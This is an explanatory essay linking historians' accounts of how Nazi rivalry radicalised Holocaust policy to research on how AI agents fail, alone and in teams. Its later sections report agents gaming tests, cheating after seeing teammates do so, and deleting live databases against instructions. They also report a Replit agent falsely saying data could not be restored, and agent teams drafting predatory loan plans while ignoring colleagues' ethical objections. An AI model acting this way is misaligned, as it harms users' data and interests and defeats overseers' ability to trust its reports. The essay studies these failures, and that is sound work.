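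The functionalist Martin Broszat went furthest in the other direction, suggesting that nobody ever made a single decision to kill all of Europe's Jews. According to Browning's *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution*, Broszat thought that Hitler's pressure for deportations and the stalled invasion of the Soviet Union had led the regime into a "blind alley". It was deporting people eastward with nowhere to put them. In his account, local officials started killing as a way out, and the killings gradually grew into a program.

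Browning found two weaknesses in this argument. First, Broszat relied heavily on the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, which mentioned no extermination plan in late 1941. But Goebbels was badly informed. In March 1942 he was still writing about the Madagascar plan, weeks after even junior officials in the Foreign Office knew it had been abandoned. Second, German planners openly expected millions of people in the Soviet Union to starve once Germany took their food, so they can hardly have thought that Europe's Jews would survive deportation there.

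### How rivalry made policy more extreme

Mommsen called the process "cumulative radicalization". Kershaw's *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"* (1995) uses the term for a build-up of forces within the regime that pushed one another into more radical measures and became harder and harder to deflect.

Nazi persecution of Jews escalated partly because officials created emergencies and then treated them as reasons for harsher action. Each conquest brought more Jews under German control than emigration had removed. The authorities forced them into ghettos without enough food, and some officials in Lodz then cited the unbearable conditions as a reason to kill people who couldn't work. Hitler also protected violent antisemites from prosecution. Party activists, who had little influence over most other policies, turned to persecuting Jews partly because few powerful groups opposed it.

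Browning adds that no official could gain an advantage over a rival by proposing moderation. This alone could make policy more extreme without anyone planning each step, because policy becomes harsher when a leader rewards only the harsher proposals. The process resembles the one Alchian described among competing firms, except that Hitler's rewards, rather than profit, set the direction. The same rivalry under a leader with other aims would have pushed policy in a different direction.

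Kershaw explains how officials knew what would be rewarded. His title comes from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a senior official in the food ministry, who said that Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted from above, so everyone had a duty "to try to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". Anyone who guessed wrong would soon notice, he said, and the reward for guessing right would be legal confirmation later.

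In Kershaw's account, Hitler gave competing groups a common cause, prompted them to act, and approved what they did. People could help carry out the regime's policy without sharing his beliefs, as when a businessman cast doubt on a competitor's ancestry or someone denounced a neighbor to the secret police over a private quarrel.

Guessing what a leader wants is ordinary behavior. In Hulme's *Final Solutions*, Kershaw says that many of his colleagues at the University of Sheffield could be described as working toward its vice chancellor. Working toward Hitler was different because of the goals he stood for.

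### July 1941 to November 1942

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, SS units totaling about 3,000 men followed the army and shot mainly Jewish men. On July 16 Hitler told senior Nazis that the conquered land would become a "Garden of Eden", and that the best way to pacify it was to shoot anyone who even looked askance at the Germans. As far as the records show, he gave no explicit order to kill all the Jews there. Himmler responded by assigning nearly 19,000 more men to the killing and traveling to the front to urge them on. By August the units were also shooting women and children in large numbers. At Kamenets-Podolsk in Ukraine, they killed 23,600 people in three days.

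Hitler was more cautious about Jews in the rest of Europe. On July 31 Göring authorized Heydrich to prepare a plan for a "total solution of the Jewish question", but in August Hitler refused requests from Heydrich and Goebbels to begin deporting Jews from Germany. On September 2 an SS officer, Rolf-Heinz Höppner, complained in a memo that he couldn't plan properly because he didn't know whether the regime meant to keep deportees alive or have them "totally eradicated". Höppner may not have been told of a decision, but Browning reasonably takes the memo as a sign that even men willing to murder every Jew in Europe were waiting for Hitler to decide.

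In mid-September, with the army advancing again, Hitler changed his mind about the deportations. Himmler wrote to Arthur Greiser, the governor of the Warthegau, a part of western Poland that Germany had annexed. He said 60,000 Jews from Germany would spend the winter in the Lodz ghetto before being sent further east. The official in charge of the Lodz district protested that there was no room, but the first train left on October 15.

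Within a few weeks, the commander of a unit that had been murdering disabled patients was searching the Warthegau for a killing site. He consulted his superiors in Berlin, then returned to build a killing center at the village of Chelmno. The center used gas vans that Heydrich had ordered, and killing began there in early December. Greiser himself recommended to Himmler the murder of 100,000 of the region's Jews. According to Kershaw's *Improvised Genocide?* (1992), the unit at Chelmno had killed about 70,000 Jews from the Lodz ghetto alone by the beginning of October 1942.

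Decisions in Berlin during the same autumn show that the aim had changed from expulsion to murder. In October 1941 Spain offered to move about 2,000 Spanish Jews from France to Morocco. Heydrich refused because in Morocco they would be out of reach of the measures planned for after the war. A government that only wanted Jews out of Europe would have accepted. Within a week the regime had banned all Jewish emigration. In December the ministry for the occupied east told its commissioner in the Baltic that economic considerations were irrelevant to the "Jewish problem".

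According to a lecture published by Facing History & Ourselves, Hitler had already decided on the genocide before 15 men met at the Wannsee conference in January 1942, although many people believe that officials made the decision there.

Greiser's later letters show how much freedom a local leader could claim. In May 1942 he proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that they could not keep the killings secret and that someone would have to ask Hitler. In November Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask again, since Hitler had told him to use his own judgment about the Jews.

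### What historians agree on

By the 1990s the two sides had moved much closer. Browning reports that most historians now think the decisions came in several steps during 1941 and early 1942, and that cooperation between the SS, the army, civilian administrators and economic planners mattered more than their rivalries. In the Warthegau, the SS and the party leadership worked together harmoniously, according to a book on Greiser reviewed in The New York Review of Books, although they were often rivals elsewhere in the east.

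Browning, who called himself a "moderate functionalist", told Hulme that Hitler acted like a traffic cop, signaling stop, wait or go to proposals from subordinates. Kershaw agreed, and called Hitler the "indispensable mainspring" of the regime's actions. By 1997 Mommsen, too, thought the old conflict between functionalists and intentionalists was disappearing.

Historians still dispute the date of the decision to kill all of Europe's Jews. Browning places it in September and October 1941 and thinks that military success emboldened Hitler and his subordinates. Others attribute it to frustration when the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, or to America's entry into the war in December. Mommsen leaned toward April 1942 or later but admitted that few colleagues agreed. *The Origins of Operation Reinhard* argues for a separate decision, in the early autumn of 1941, to kill the 2.5 million Jews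 of central Poland. Historians may never settle the question from the surviving documents, because the SS destroyed important files and Hitler put little in writing.

Historians also disagree about how much of the killing to attribute to local officials rather than Berlin, and about the role of economic motives. Christoph Dieckmann and Christian Gerlach have argued that food shortages set off or sped up the killing in some places. Browning thinks ideology mattered more overall, since the regime killed large numbers of Jewish workers while it was short of labor.

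### Disorder with a shared aim

The Holocaust shows that a badly organized government can murder people quickly and on an enormous scale. Browning estimates that 75–80% of the victims were already dead when Germany lost the battle of Stalingrad in early 1943.

Disorder helped defeat some of the regime's other projects. In 1939 Himmler proposed to expel 7.5 million Poles and 500,000 Jews from western Poland and settle ethnic Germans there. The first attempts caused chaos, and in the spring of 1940 Göring and Hans Frank, who governed central Poland, nearly stopped them. In Mommsen's view, the resettlement program failed almost completely, and the regime carried through only one part of it, the murder of the Jews.

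Resettlement was probably harder, because trains, farms, food and settlers all had to be available at the right time. It also had stronger opponents, such as Göring, who persuaded Hitler that it had to wait until Germany had won the war. But when Frank complained in 1942 that Himmler was taking Jewish workers out of the arms factories, Hitler told him to settle the matter with Himmler.

The officials who carried out the Holocaust argued about money, methods and who was in charge, but they broadly agreed on getting rid of the Jews. They also had a leader who set the direction and could stop any major step. The Holocaust therefore can't show that conflicting offices would do comparable harm without a common aim. At NASA, by contrast, nobody wanted to lose a shuttle. The disorder in the Nazi state was also greatest at the top. Lower down, many people planned carefully, such as the staff who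 arranged the deportations and had 30 trucks converted into gas vans.

### Does a senseless aim make an agent incoherent?

An essay on an online AI safety forum uses Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness to describe the Holocaust and the Cambodian genocide as "messy" power-seeking, mainly because both were irrational. The Jews of Europe threatened nobody, and killing them brought the killers no real benefit. The essay suggests that an AI system might likewise be clean enough to seek power but too messy to use it for any rational goal.

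History supports part of this, since the Nazi state was far from perfectly coherent and still did immense harm. But an agent with an irrational aim can still be coherent if its choices fit together. Suppose a man spends his life trying to own every copy of a worthless stamp. He sells his house to buy more and never makes a trade that sets back his aim, so nobody could use him as a money pump.

The Nazis' aim was monstrous and rested on a false belief in a Jewish conspiracy, but people can act consistently on a false belief. Heydrich's refusal of the Spanish offer makes sense only as part of a plan to kill every Jew within reach. Killing workers during a labor shortage looks more like incoherence, because it weakened the war effort that the regime's survival depended on, but the ministry's reply in December 1941 suggests that officials had ranked their aims and put murder above production.

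Cambodia is a better example for the essay. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979, emptied the cities to create a farming society, then made people who had never farmed grow much of the rice. Hunger, executions, disease and overwork killed roughly a quarter of the population. The policy undercut its aim. But the leaders tended to blame sabotage for their failures and killed supposed traitors, which suggests that they were persisting in a false belief about farming, not pursuing conflicting goals.

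The essay's own example of a "clean" agent is a hypothetical chess program that consistently pursues a senseless aim, hijacking servers so that it can play as many games as possible.

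## Do AI systems fail inconsistently, alone and in teams?

Historians still argue about what German officials intended in 1941, partly because nobody can return those officials to the start of the year to see whether they would make the same choices again. Researchers can do almost exactly this with an AI model by asking it the same question 30 times and counting how often it makes the same mistake.

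Hägele and colleagues used this method to measure error-incoherence. Unlike Sohl-Dickstein's survey of opinions, their study measured how AI models actually fail.

### Bias and variance

The method divides a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose three models each answer a multiple-choice question ten times. The question has four options, and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

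| Model | Answers (A, B, C, D) | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Leaning | 4, 6, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Scattered | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The scattered model's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The remaining 0.72 of its error is variance. The leaning model is right just as often, but all its wrong answers are B, so its average answer is further from the correct one.

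If we asked each model the same question hundreds of times and took its most common answer, we would almost certainly get the right answer from the scattered model and a wrong one from the leaning model.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of this calculation, based on the probability a model gave each option. They found similar results with squared errors and with a count of right and wrong answers.

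The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about worrying attitudes such as a wish to survive. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

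### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that the models made less consistent errors on questions they reasoned about for longer. Sonnet 4 answered one question about its own disconnection differently almost every time it was asked.

Questions that take longer tend to be harder, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were right about as often.

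Longer reasoning may not itself cause error-incoherence. When the researchers used a setting that makes models reason for longer, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps models tend to reason for a long time when they have no clear way to reach an answer.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or less so, but this trend was noisy.

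The team also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

Repeating a task and averaging the answers can remove much of the variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the table above, averaging eight answers at a time would cut the scattered model's variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and its error-incoherence from 60% to 16%. But averaging only helps when someone can compare the answers before acting on them, so it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

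In their summary, Hägele and colleagues took the results as some support for Sohl-Dickstein's comparison with industrial accidents. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They also warned that an AI could still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal its developers had trained into it.

### Is a high share of variance reassuring?

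A 2026 forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how much error there is. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it hardly ever fails and could be extremely powerful.

The arithmetic in the table strengthens this objection. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, 99 times in 100 and answers B once. Its average error is 0.02, of which 0.0198 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 99%. The score is this high even if the model's wrong answer is always B. A high score is therefore not reassuring, since a bank clerk who steals on one day in 100, always by the same method, would also score 99%.

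The post also distinguished being unable to reach a goal from having a different goal. In the experiment with the bowl-shaped surface, the smaller models had a large bias because they got stuck on the way down, not because they were aiming for a different point. The fall in bias as models grew is therefore weak evidence about whether a very capable system would have the wrong goal.

Scheming is also hard to measure this way, because a scheming system would show no wrong aim in the tests. If it later acted consistently on its plan, the method would classify this as bias, but only if researchers had tested the situation in which it acted.

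If a model's wrong actions differ from one run to the next, many copies of it are less likely to work toward the same bad end. That would help prevent harms that need many steps or many copies working together, but it would do little to prevent harm that a single act can cause.

In a reply to the post, one of the researchers accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

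The two sides also disagree about how to summarize the results on model size, but the post's author thought the team could honestly have reported the result on task length. That result is the best supported, and the team calls it the most robust.

### How consistent are current models?

The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity’s First Exam*, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. These five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

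Small error rates compound quickly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but 16 in a row only 61% of the time.

The 86% figure can include consistent failures as well as erratic ones, because a model that always solves three variants and always fails the fourth still fails the whole group. Kelly and colleagues also built each group around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so models probably fail less often on easy questions in general. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests a specific weakness more than general disorder.

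*EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well AI agents interpret four decades of satellite images. Each model answered the same 226 questions three times, which makes it easier to separate consistent failures from inconsistent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. The 20 questions it always missed accounted for 60 of its 76 wrong answers.

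GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model on this test, was inconsistent on 100 questions, but 252 of its 404 wrong answers came from questions it always missed. The pattern was less clear for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 45 of its 89 wrong answers coming from such questions. These figures show that many failures of current models are predictable once someone knows which questions cause them. They don't show that a model kept making the same mistake, because it may have given a different wrong answer each of the three times it missed a question.

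Models' opinions are somewhat less stable than the best models' answers to easy questions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models about the same 119 positions repeatedly and found that a model contradicted its own earlier answers 13% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Different models disagreed with one another 22% of the time.

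### How often do agents cheat?

An agent can also fail by passing the check on a task without doing the task properly. AI researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a programming agent might rewrite a test so that its faulty code passes.

The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

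Even the lowest of these rates could matter for a widely used model. At 0.8%, a million runs would include 8,000 cases of cheating, although everyday tasks may give a model less incentive to cheat than the test scenarios did.

An average over scenarios can't show whether a model is erratic. A model that cheated at random in 8% of the runs of every scenario would score 8%, and so would a model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23. The second model is inconsistent between situations but entirely predictable within each one, and its developers could look for what the two scenarios have in common. Telling the two apart requires separate results for each scenario.

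Models also cheated in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which asked them to find hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated computer systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each tested in 475 runs. UK AISI found that the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating when asked about it afterwards, so asking them was not a reliable way to detect it. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

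Some cheating depends heavily on what an agent has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that someone had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated too.

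In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Knowing what each agent had seen would make its behavior much easier to predict, though the agents might seem erratic to someone who knew only the overall cheating rate. Their cheating varied with what they had seen, much as the crimes of Gottfredson and Hirschi's offenders vary with their opportunities.

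### Agents that destroy data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had told the agent not to make any changes without his permission, it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could.

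The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence that the deletion was impulsive, because the model learned to write from text that includes many human apologies. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. This situational prevention works whether the agent deletes data by accident, on impulse or as part of a plan.

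The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a program that carries out commands on a user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Because the folder didn't exist, the computer renamed each file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before.

In this accident, the agent made one mistake and then acted consistently on a false belief, so its errors in that attempt were closely related. Another attempt might have created the folder and moved the files without trouble. An agent can therefore be inconsistent between attempts and very consistent within one, which is part of what Hägele and colleagues' measure leaves out.

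Nobody reran either case from the same starting point, so we can't tell whether the agents would usually have made these mistakes. Gray Swan's tests include a similar case under controlled conditions. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

It is hard to know how common such incidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, including 622 of destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm, and about 79% as minor or negligible. The website describes these as "reports, not verified events". People are also more likely to post about a lost database than about an agent that did its job,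 and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period.

Journalists have also reported sustained, purposeful misconduct by agents, including deception and unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly divide large jobs among several AI agents. An AI organization is a team of agents with different roles that communicate and work on a common task. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein (2026), tested whether such teams behave as well as a single agent using the same model.

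They built 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were for a consulting firm, where agents played managers, specialists and interns, emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Each of these ten tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The other two were for a software team, where a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code.

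In one consulting task, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The lender Countrywide once paid $335 million to settle claims that it had done this by steering minority borrowers into more expensive loans. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and proposed financial health programs instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, and included a plan for attracting less attention from regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

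On average across the tasks, Opus 4.1 teams had higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents. In the consulting tasks, AI graders scored ethics from 1 to 7 using principles from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more often, since refusals received a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

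To check the AI graders, crowdworkers who were not specialists in ethics or law rated 74 of the proposals by what each would do if carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups favored single agents, but the human ratings showed a smaller difference and varied more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the crowdworkers would rate a randomly chosen single-agent proposal above a randomly chosen team proposal about 73% of the time, and the AI graders would do so about 89% of the time.

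### Why did the teams behave worse?

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main reasons. The first was how the teams divided the work. A manager gave each agent a narrow job, such as a web search or a financial projection, and usually left the ethical limits out of the instructions. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow roles just did their jobs. An agent working alone had to consider the whole problem, and it always discussed the ethics.

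The software team showed the same pattern when it had to recommend news articles. Some of the articles were false, and the researchers had made the false ones attract more views on average. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs. The team used only a language model in 37 of 50 runs and almost never added explicit safeguards.

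The second reason was that agents failed to correct one another. In the consulting firm, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to them, so an agent that refused to take part had little effect on the final proposal. In one run of the news task, a programmer agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

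Changing the structure of the consulting firm made little difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without. Simple forms of review didn't close the gap either. Vaid's experiments suggest that review may fail partly because showing a team what it did wrong can also teach it how to cheat. In those experiments, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat cheated too, even though an AI reviewer had rejected it.

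### Which models and tasks does this apply to?

The result depends strongly on the model. Shen and colleagues tested five models, and Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. For the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks, falling from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in a task about which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It did not shrink in the news task.

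The researchers found no general gap between working alone and in teams for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. This isn't entirely reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both settings. GPT-5-mini's teams often couldn't follow instructions such as how to format an email.

The researchers also chose tasks that rewarded unethical behavior. In the news task, for example, no solution could both get the most views and avoid all misinformation. Such tasks can show that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Nobody carried out the consulting proposals, and a real bank's lawyers might have stopped the loan plan. Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic scenarios, a model's good behavior does not carry over to a team.

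### Did the teams fail like human organizations?

The agents in each AI team shared a goal, unlike the departments in Cyert and March's account of the firm. The Opus 4.1 teams pursued their goal more effectively than single agents did but lost track of a limit on how they should pursue it, so the harm didn't come from plain disorder.

Robodebt is a closer comparison, because the proposal that reached the Cabinet left out the lawyers' warning, much as the teams' proposals left out concerns that some agents had raised. Like Terry Carney, the agents who objected could recognize the problem but had no power to stop the project. But Robodebt failed even to save money, and some of the Australian officials behaved dishonestly, while most of the AI agents seem to have done narrow jobs without considering the project as a whole.

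Like NASA's engineers, Vaid's agents came to accept something after seeing others accept it. This took years of flights and a long series of formal reviews at NASA, but the agents needed only one example. Many copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

Shen and colleagues ran each consulting task 15 times, so they could also check whether a team's behavior was typical. On the bank's task, the team runs clustered at high business scores and low ethics scores and hardly overlapped with the single-agent runs. Individual proposals varied, but the shift toward profit was consistent, which looks more like bias than variance in Hägele and colleagues' terms.

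## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Criminologists study people, who grow older, fear prison and exist in only one copy. None of this is clearly true of AI agents, so a finding about offenders may not hold for agents that behave the same way.

### Are AIs psychopaths?

The best-known comparison between AI systems and human offenders is the headline that calls AI systems psychopaths. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, Nerantzi (2025) took such headlines seriously and asked which AI systems and which psychopaths the comparison could apply to.

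Her comparison covers only one kind of psychopath and one kind of AI. The psychopaths are "subclinical", meaning that they lack empathy and remorse but are neither impulsive nor erratic, and they often succeed in business. The AI systems are rational agents in the textbook sense, which choose whatever action has the best expected result for their goal. Both can work out how to achieve their goals and have no guilt or compassion to hold them back. One example is a chess program that would blackmail its opponent if that helped it win.

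With those restrictions, the comparison describes an agent that plans and is fairly coherent, so we can't learn much from it about an erratic one. The psychopathic killers in Woodworth and Porter's study are a different group from the one Nerantzi has in mind, because the checklist used to identify them counts impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term plans as signs of psychopathy.

Psychopaths and AI systems also lack guilt for different reasons. Psychopaths are conscious people with an emotional impairment, whereas AI systems, in Nerantzi's view, don't feel anything. She thinks the comparison is still useful in law, where the question is whether someone without moral emotions can be responsible for a crime. The difference matters more for predicting behavior. When psychologists asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some answered that it isn't socially acceptable,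 as if it were a matter of manners. A language model's answer would depend on the text it learned from and its later training, and might be excellent whether or not the model feels anything.

The evidence on behavior doesn't fit the label very well either. The Claude agent that refused to target a bank's most profitable customers gave up business on ethical grounds, which an agent that only calculated profit would not do. When it worked in a team, the same model behaved much more as Nerantzi describes.

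### A steady pull or a roll of the dice?

Low self-control is a lasting pull toward immediate rewards, but an AI model's behavior can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with rewards. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then usually drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an agent tidying a company's files gives "archive" a probability of 99% and "delete" 1%. In about one run out of 100, it will draw "delete" and carry on from there. The calculation is the same in all 100 runs, so a stronger pull toward some reward doesn't explain the deletion.

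Developers can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word. The agent will then archive the files almost every time, but it will delete them almost every time if a slightly different request raises the probability of "delete" to 51%. Differences in wording and context can therefore make a model seem erratic even when there is little randomness in its choices.

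Training can also produce something closer to low self-control. If a developer rewards an agent whenever its work passes an automatic check, the agent may learn to pass by the quickest route available. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's results also differ widely between models, much as offending differs between people.

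METR believes that a test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly reflects the test rather than the model. Low self-control is also supposed to show up in accidents and heavy drinking as well as in theft. If AI models had an equivalent trait, the ones that cheat most on programming tasks would also mislead customers most and be the most careless with data. It is unclear whether they do. If they don't, a model's cheating rate will predict little about its other behavior.

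### Erratic between runs, skilled within one

Impulsive people often lack the patience for complicated crimes, but an AI agent that behaves differently from one run to the next can still work skillfully through a long task in each run. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements for public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A year and a half earlier, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, on a different and easier set of tasks. It attributed the growth in task length mainly to models becoming more reliable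 and adapting to their mistakes.

Inconsistency protects us less from long crimes if the offender can adapt to mistakes. An offender who completes each of 20 steps 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of finishing, but a second try at each step would raise that to 44%.

These figures measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times faster would finish a week's work in one working day. A person who plans an attack for a week gives relatives and classmates time to notice, but an agent could plan and finish something complicated within a day, before anyone looked at its work.

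"Half the time" is also ambiguous. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern limits how much anyone can gain by running an agent repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success on about 94% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, they would do so on only about 65%.

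Agents are probably less capable in ordinary work than these figures suggest, because the figures come from tasks whose results a computer can check. On tasks that needed judgment, the models did much worse. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

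AI models can also handle only short tasks if they have to be reliable. Faisal reports a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from Google's and OpenAI's own data. If the models have to succeed 80% of the time, the real tasks they can handle take a person only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

The measurement is uncertain because METR mostly had to estimate how long people would take on the newer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change a model's measured task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured length of one work week could therefore be anything from about two working days to more than two work weeks.

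Some serious crimes require the kind of judgment these models lack, such as how to keep an investor's trust for years. In other crimes, success is as easy to check as in a programming exercise, as when a hacker sees immediately whether a password has worked.

### A million copies

Suppose a million copies of an agent work every day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of doing something harmful. If the copies fail independently, they will cause about 100 harmful acts a day. Now suppose a single trigger makes all of them fail together on one day in 10,000, and they never fail otherwise. The average is the same, but people would see no harm for about 27 years, on average, and then a million harmful acts at once.

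| | Ordinary day | Worst day in 10,000 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | about 100 | about 140 | 100 |
| Shared trigger | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The copies don't have to communicate for this to happen. The trigger could be a faulty update, or a popular web page with misleading instructions. Ordinary software already fails this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

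Human offenders are rarely so alike. When New York City lost power one night in July 1977, looting broke out in many neighborhoods and the police arrested more than 3,000 people, or roughly one New Yorker in 2,000. Many looters got away, but even if there were 20 for every arrest, 99% of the city did not join in, although nearly everyone had lost power.

Copies of one AI model do make similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of ten agents answer forecasting questions. When the agents used the same model, the average correlation between their errors was 0.68, and they tended to be all right or all wrong together. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

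equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten agents come out at about 1.4 and a million at about 1.5, so adding copies hardly helps.

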